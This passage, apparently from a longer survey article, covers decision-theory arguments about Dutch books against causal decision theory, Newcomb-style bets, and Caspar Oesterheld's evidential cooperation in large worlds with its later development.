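Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued more generally that for any act an agent might actually take, the expected utility she calculates causally should equal her expected utility conditional on the act. His first version of the argument, from 2019, used Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death has predicted where a person will be and she must decide whether to stay or run. She thinks she is equally likely to do either, so by CDT's calculation she has a 50% chance of escape whichever she chooses. As she chooses, she can also pay 1 unit for a bet that returns 3 if she survives, which is a good deal at those odds. Once she has chosen, however, she expects to die. A bookie then offers her half a unit if she agrees to pay 3 if she survives, and she accepts. The two payments of 3 would cancel out, so she loses half a unit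 whether or not she survives.

In 2020 Demski moved the first bet to just before the decision and made the second bet part of the decision itself. Let a be an act with causal expected utility C and conditional expected utility E. If E is greater than C, the bookie sells a bet that pays the agent's actual utility minus C if she does a, and pays nothing otherwise. If C is greater, the bet pays C minus her actual utility if she does a. Before she decides, she values the bet at P(a) times the difference between C and E, so she buys it for less than that. While she is deciding, the bookie offers to buy it back for half of what she paid. She now evaluates a causally and expects a utility of C from it, so she expects the bet to pay nothing on average if she does a. It also pays nothing if she does anything else, so she sells it back whatever she does.

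Take the 90% predictor in Newcomb's problem and an agent who thinks herself equally likely to take one box or two. For one-boxing, C is $500,000 and E is $900,000. The bookie scales the bet down to a thousandth so that it won't affect her choice. If she takes one box, she receives $500 if the million is there and pays $500 if it isn't. Before deciding, she values this at

0.5 × (0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $500) = $200

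and buys it for $100. During the decision she sells it back for $50, and she is $50 poorer whichever boxes she takes.

The possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely. If she gives herself a 1% chance of one-boxing, C falls to $108,000 and the bet is worth $7.92. If she is certain to take both boxes, the bet is worth nothing, and C and E are equal for two-boxing. A convinced two-boxer who is certain of her choice is therefore safe from this loss. Demski accepted this, but replied that real agents are rarely certain what they will do and that a decision theory should also give good advice to people who may not follow it.

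Demski argued that the agent makes no new observation between the two bets, so we can't defend her by saying that she has learned what she is doing by the second bet. Even if she did learn something, she would sell the bet back whatever it was, so she should not have bought it.

One commenter objected that offering a bet can change what an act is evidence of. An agent slightly prefers the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray disrupted her reasoning. Going right loses her 10 units and being hit by a cosmic ray loses her 1,000, so C for going right is −10 and E is −1,010. If the bookie tries to exploit the gap between C and E with a bet that pays 12 units if she goes right unharmed, going right becomes her best choice. It then no longer suggests that a ray has hit her, so the gap disappears.

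Demski answered by making the bets tiny. If a ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the agent, she will pay a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if she goes right because a ray hit her. He thought she would sell the bet back during the decision for a tenth of what she paid. Another commenter, discussing a similar case about seizures, doubted that she would sell. An agent who knows that her body may not carry out her decision has a reason to keep the bet even as she decides to go left. Demski's argument is more convincing for an agent who is unsure what she will decide than for one who fears an accident.

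### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed had used bets against CDT in his 2014 book, in a case called Newcomb insurance. The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. Before anyone opens it, she must bet on the prediction. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. These are her total payoffs:

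| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, EDT and CDT both recommend betting "right" at the second stage. A causal decision theorist who foresees this will end up in the first or third row, depending on which prediction she thought more likely at the start. Whatever the prediction, she could have had $50 more by choosing the fourth row instead of the first, or the second instead of the third.

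Ahmed was criticizing a popular argument for two-boxing. In Schwarz's statement, the argument relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. One-boxers violate this principle in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed wanted to show that causal decision theorists violate it too, and that the principle therefore gives no reason to prefer CDT. An evidential decision theorist facing the same choices takes one box and bets "right", and also violates the principle.

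Neal replies that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance without fantastic technology. Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time and a participant uses CDT to choose a whole plan. Only the second and fourth rows are undominated. If she leans toward taking two boxes and betting "wrong", the predictor probably foresaw two boxes, so the plan is worth $15 on average. Taking one box and betting "wrong" is certain to yield $75, so she switches to that plan. But then the predictor probably foresaw one box, and the plan she abandoned is worth $135 on average.

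Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between "1" and "2" until a hidden timer runs out. The number she ends on may depend on a thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. She is in effect choosing at random, so a predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail to be right about her 80% of the time, and sorting people into categories would not be enough. Neal argues that she then cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, and that CDT also favors taking one box and betting "right", for close to $125.

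The instability arises for someone who chooses a whole plan, or who ignores what she will do at the second stage. Neal grants that an agent who expects to bet "right" seems to reach a stable decision, though he doubts that her first impressions should determine it. He argues that many thoughtful participants would use an unstable method, and that in a proper Newcomb problem their choices must be predictable too.

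He suggests that the same reasoning might rule out Adversarial Offer, but leaves this open. This would be harder to show because the seller can profit from any accuracy above 50%, and a buyer who sticks to the beliefs he held before deliberating never vacillates. Neal's participants are also human, so his argument does not cover a program whose code the seller can read.

### Losses under other theories

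How much a causal decision theorist loses can depend on which version of CDT she follows. In another of Ahmed's cases, pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected it and earns $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses the button and takes the bet, she is sure to lose $0.50. Ahmed thought that CDT requires this of anyone who thinks the predictor more likely than not expected her to press. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that she should no longer hold this belief after deliberating. If she settles on the best of the stable choices, she doesn't press the button, takes the bet and expects to win $0.50. Under the same rule, she takes one box and bets "right" when Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds a coin toss to Newcomb insurance.

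Schwarz finds a case by the causal decision theorist Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the one before. Suppose she picks A. If she expects to keep it, B should contain $100. If she expects to swap, A should contain the bill and B nothing. Either way, swapping looks $100 better before the $60 fee, so under CDT she should always swap. If the predictor is perfect, she always loses $60, while an evidential decision theorist keeps her box and breaks even. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow nonetheless urges caution about such consequences and argues that a sequence of individually rational choices can turn out badly. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem because the predictor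 gives worse boxes to people who follow CDT.

Evidential decision theorists have problems too, and Oesterheld and Conitzer list several, including one by Frank Arntzenius about two baseball teams. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before Mary chooses between them, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If it will, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if it won't, she would rather lose $1 than $2. So under EDT she always bets on the Red Sox, and loses an average of $0.70 per game. A causal decision theorist bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70. Ahmed defends EDT by arguing that Mary should no longer rely on the 90% figure once she has more specific information. Mary also has to bet, whereas the buyer in Adversarial Offer can decline to buy.

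Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and observes that for almost any two theories one can find cases that favor each. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions used to charge EDT and CDT with inconsistency lead to a similar charge against any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

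Even where CDT loses and EDT does not, other theories do as well as EDT. Wolfgang Spohn's revised causal theory recommends one-boxing, as does functional decision theory, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think that neither would buy a box from the seller. Demski did not take his argument as a reason to prefer EDT either. He thought that causal and conditional expectations should agree for any act with a nonzero probability, but that an agent might still need to calculate them separately, because he believed that agents who reason directly from conditional expectations go wrong in a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

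## The argument's place in the work on multiverse-wide cooperation

Oesterheld's interest in correlated choices extended beyond problems about boxes and bets. In August 2017 he used such choices to argue that people should take account of the values of strangers in parts of the universe they will never see.

He was still at the Foundational Research Institute, which looked for ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. According to the *Annual Review 2017* of its parent organization, the Effective Altruism Foundation, Oesterheld and Treutlein gave conference talks on problems in decision theory that year and wrote short articles about the subject on their personal websites. The institute also published Oesterheld's long paper, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, and an introduction to its main idea by Lukas Gloor, whose conversation with Oesterheld had prompted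 it. For 2018, the foundation planned more work on decision theory, including which theory an artificial intelligence ought to follow and which one, if any, existing algorithms implement.

The May essay does not mention the multiverse, and the paper's reference list does not include the essay. The essay and the paper share an author, a year and an argument about medical cases, but that isn't enough to show that one developed from the other.

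### The donation game

The paper starts from superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating because similar reasoners will reach the same decision. Hofstadter tested the idea on friends and colleagues for a 1983 article, and Oesterheld adapts his game. Twenty people get the same letter, and each must reply with a C or a D without consulting the others. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about her own money. According to the letter, the organizer picked people who think alike about odd problems like this one.

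Each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D than by sending C, so D dominates C.

Suppose that the other players are all equally likely to cooperate, and that this probability may depend on what she does. Her expected payoffs under EDT are

C: $38 × P(another player cooperates|C)

D: $5 + $38 × P(another player cooperates|D)

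C is better if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. If the others were exact copies of her, the difference would be 100 points. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability in both lines, so D is worth $5 more and she always defects.

In Hofstadter's trial, 14 people defected and 6 cooperated. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, assumed that everybody went through the same mental process he did. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he expected about a third of the players to cooperate. He then calculated that he would get about three times as much by defecting. He based his forecast on the other players' similarity to him, but held the forecast fixed when he compared his two options, as CDT requires.

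There is a little evidence on whether other people do the same. Oesterheld cites a 2009 study by Fischer in which people cooperated more in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they thought their opponent was more likely to choose as they did. They may have been reasoning evidentially, though people who have decided to cooperate may also come to expect cooperation from others.

### When a player learns what the others will do

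Oesterheld imagines a player who has written C on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker has read such cards for years and can predict them almost perfectly. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Given this information, the probability that any other player cooperates is almost the same whether she sends C or D. She can expect about $2 if she sends C and $7 if she sends D, so EDT now recommends D.

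A player who has heard the postal worker's prediction has a good reason not to rely on the correlation, like Susan once she has noticed her craving. But the other players heard similar predictions and defected for the same reason. All of them are poorer because the postal worker gave them accurate information, and Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A player who had committed herself to cooperating before going to the post office could have expected similar players to do the same. He favors a general habit of following the policy one would have chosen before getting the information, which is called updatelessness.

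People seem to defect more in a prisoner's dilemma once they know what the other player has done. In an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, participants defected 97% of the time after learning that the other player had defected, 84% after learning that the other had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know the other's choice. Evidential reasoning would explain the difference, but the standard explanation is that people are irrational. Oesterheld doubted that people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

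### From twenty players to a large universe

Oesterheld thought superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth. They often know a lot about each other, and they can usually reward cooperation and punish defection, so they have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. There are also too few of them for weak correlations between their decisions to add up to much.

None of this applies to distant civilizations. Several theories in cosmology imply that space is infinite, or at least that it contains vast numbers of agents too far away for us to affect or observe. Oesterheld calls any universe of this size a "multiverse". Some of its inhabitants presumably think about problems like the donation game much as we do, but have different goals. If they also care about what happens far away, each can promote the others' values where it lives.

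For example, suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, an art lover already has plenty of art and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. The two cannot interact, but if they reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too. Oesterheld called cooperation on this basis multiverse-wide superrationality, and researchers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

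Nobody expects distant agents to be close copies of us. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of them don't correlate with us on this question, and that our cooperating makes each of the rest only 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion agents in that remainder, we can still expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. He adds that this isn't a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge reward, as long as the agents' choices are mostly independent of one another. If each ball in a box of a million independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, one can be confident that many are blue. The comparison fails if a single doubt applies to all the agents at once, such as doubt about whether our choices are evidence about anyone but near-copies, because adding more agents doesn't remove that doubt.

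How much should an agent give up for the others? Oesterheld works out a simplified case with n agents whose choices are perfectly correlated. Each can produce b_u units of utility for her own values, or b_other units for each of k agents picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any one decision, and there are n decisions, so she expects

n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other

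Helping is therefore better exactly when k × b_other > b_u. With k = 1, she should help a stranger's values whenever she can do more for them than for her own.

This result requires strong symmetry assumptions. All the agents face the same choice, they can all benefit from distant actions to the same extent, and helping one neither helps nor harms the rest. Units of utility must also be comparable between agents. Oesterheld called these assumptions unrealistic and offered the calculation as an illustration.

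Cooperating can be worthwhile even if your correlation with other agents is far from perfect. Suppose a billion agents share your values, a billion have some other set of values, and your cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. You can then expect 10 million more agents with the other values to produce b_other for your values, and 10 million more who share your values to give up b_u. You also give up b_u yourself, but this is negligible by comparison, so cooperating is worthwhile if b_other is greater than b_u, just as it would be with perfect correlation. The condition is stricter if you correlate more closely with agents who share your values. If your cooperating makes them 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate and the others only 1, b_other has to be more than 50 times b_u.

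### The chewing gum problem

An agent who reasons like this seems open to the old complaint that EDT gives bad medical advice. Oesterheld takes up the complaint with an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory. One study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers have a gene, CGTA, and gives these death rates:

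| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum protects people in both columns. Chewers die more often because the gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing.

EDT's recommendation depends on how strongly chewing is evidence of the gene. Suppose a person thinks she has a 95% chance of having the gene if she chews and 5% if she doesn't. Her chance of dying is then about 85% if she chews and 15% if she abstains, so EDT recommends abstaining. If her chance of having the gene is 50% either way, her chance of dying is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she abstains, so EDT recommends chewing.

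Oesterheld replies that the correlation between similar reasoners differs in kind from that between gum and abscesses. The gene causes both gum chewing and abscesses, whereas superrational agents reach the same decision because they reason similarly, just as two children who divide 507 by 13 correctly both get 39 because that is the answer. Some decision theories, including Yudkowsky's and Spohn's, count such logical correlations but ignore those that come from a shared cause, so their followers cooperate in the donation game and also chew gum.

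An evidential decision theorist can't use this reply, because she takes conditional probabilities into account regardless of what explains them. But Oesterheld also gives the tickle defense, as he did in the essay. Someone who decides by applying EDT to the published figures isn't acting on a craving, so her decision may be no evidence about her genes, just as wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know that a sprinkler has been on.

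The same defense doesn't remove the correlations that cooperation needs. An agent can notice a craving for gum before she decides whether to chew, but she can't know where her reasoning about the donation game leads until she has finished it. Her conclusion is therefore still evidence about people who reason as she does.

### How far other decision theories can follow

The case for cooperating does not depend on EDT in particular. Oesterheld thought most non-causal decision theories support superrationality, and he meant to be neutral among those that do. He put functional, timeless and updateless decision theory in this group, along with Spohn's revision of CDT.

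An orthodox causal decision theorist can justify cooperation in some cases. Suppose she learns that someone will copy her atom by atom tonight, and that she will play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. If she does nothing, she and all her copies will defect. But before she is copied, she can affect what they will do, so she has a causal reason to commit herself to cooperating, by self-hypnosis if necessary. This reason doesn't extend to agents elsewhere in the universe, who are not copies of her future self.

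The exception is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that the universe constantly splits into branches. A causal decision theorist who accepts it expects enormous numbers of near-copies of herself to appear after she makes a commitment. Oesterheld thought she would therefore have reason to cooperate with them, which gives a weaker version of his conclusion.

### A wager for people who prefer CDT

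Treutlein and Oesterheld made another argument for causal decision theorists in an unpublished 2017 paper, *A Wager for Evidential Decision Theory*. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, including Oesterheld and Treutlein, published a version of it in 2021 as *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which addresses altruists who think that CDT is probably right but are not certain.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. Under EDT, taking one box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking one. If the agent gives EDT a probability of 1%, the weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for two-boxing. She should therefore take both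 boxes unless the stakes under EDT become more than 11.25 times larger.

Correlated agents can raise the stakes under EDT without raising them under CDT. If her taking one box makes a distant agent in a similar situation 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, that agent adds 1% of 8.8 lives to the stakes under EDT. With 1,025 such agents, the stakes under EDT are 11.25 times what they were. MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 small compared with the number of people who may live in the future.

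The main doubt is whether one should hedge between theories of rational choice. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with the example of a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. It seems reckless not to pay $5 to read it before making a choice on which lives depend, although followers of either theory would call the $5 a waste. But the agent needs a further theory to weigh the two against each other, and she may be uncertain about that one too, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether one ought to hedge. They also find that in an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite outcomes, any nonzero probability for EDT is enough for hedging to favor EDT's recommendation, which some readers may take as a reason to distrust hedging.

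Correlations do not always raise the stakes under EDT. If the agent's only correlate is an evil twin who will use his winnings to undo half of her good work, the stakes are halved. If most distant agents tend to do the opposite of what she does, even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

The wager is aimed at people like Lewis, who accept the forecast but think it irrelevant to the choice. It has much less force for the people Oesterheld had in mind in his essay. If someone doubts that her choice is evidence about distant agents, both theories recommend the same choice, so she has nothing to hedge against.

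### Unknown correlations

Such a person might say that her choices are evidence only about near-copies of herself, who share her values and don't need her help. Oesterheld replied that agents with all kinds of goals can use the same decision theory. But he admitted that nobody has a general method for working out how the decisions of different agents correlate.

Oesterheld thought negative correlations implausible, because on learning that one agent had cooperated we would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. He also pointed to a mathematical limit. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), because if A does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. In a large population, the possible benefit from positive correlations is therefore far greater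 than the possible harm from negative ones. The strength of this argument depends on how probable one thinks each pattern is.

Another objection is that we know too little about distant values to promote them. Oesterheld answered that we don't know how common our own values are either. Values differ a good deal even among people on Earth, so nobody has much reason to think their own are the most common. Some actions could also help without such knowledge. He thought perhaps the most important was to make sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

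Agents who know each other's values must still agree on what to do for each other. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which the agents can't communicate. In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gains 1 unit of utility for every unit that either of them spends on her goals. Bob has diminishing returns to each person's spending, and gains √(2x) when one of them spends x units on his goals. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4. If each spends 2.25 units on Bob's goals, she gets 10.5 and he gets about 4.2. Both do better under either arrangement than without cooperation, but Alice prefers the first and Bob the second.

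Treutlein suggests that both agents might think of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. But under this solution, a group of agents can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. The gains from cooperation shrink if agents think that most others share their values. In one of Treutlein's models, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability that another agent has different values, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gain.

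Treutlein also raises a difficulty that goes back to the question in Oesterheld's essay. Newcomb's problem states the predictor's accuracy, which a reader can believe or doubt, but we have to estimate for ourselves the probability that a distant agent will cooperate if we do. This requires working out what a similar but not identical reasoner would conclude while she is trying to work out the same thing about us. Treutlein thinks that an agent therefore can't settle her conditional probabilities before choosing, because forming them already requires some choices. Max Daniel, who also worked at the institute in 2017, commented on a draft that this was connected to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans. Treutlein leaves the nature of the correlations open and assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks an infinite universe is more likely.

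### Later work

By the end of 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation thought its researchers had done most of the easy work on the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several more pieces from 2018 and then none until 2023, when Treutlein published his model and Lukas Finnveden wrote eight articles. Some of Finnveden's articles are about agents in asymmetrical positions, and others are about whether human choices are analogous to those of AIs. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred added an explainer and a set of replies to objections in 2024, and Oesterheld discussed ECL on a podcast in 2025. The list has no entries for 2026, and the Center now says that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities".
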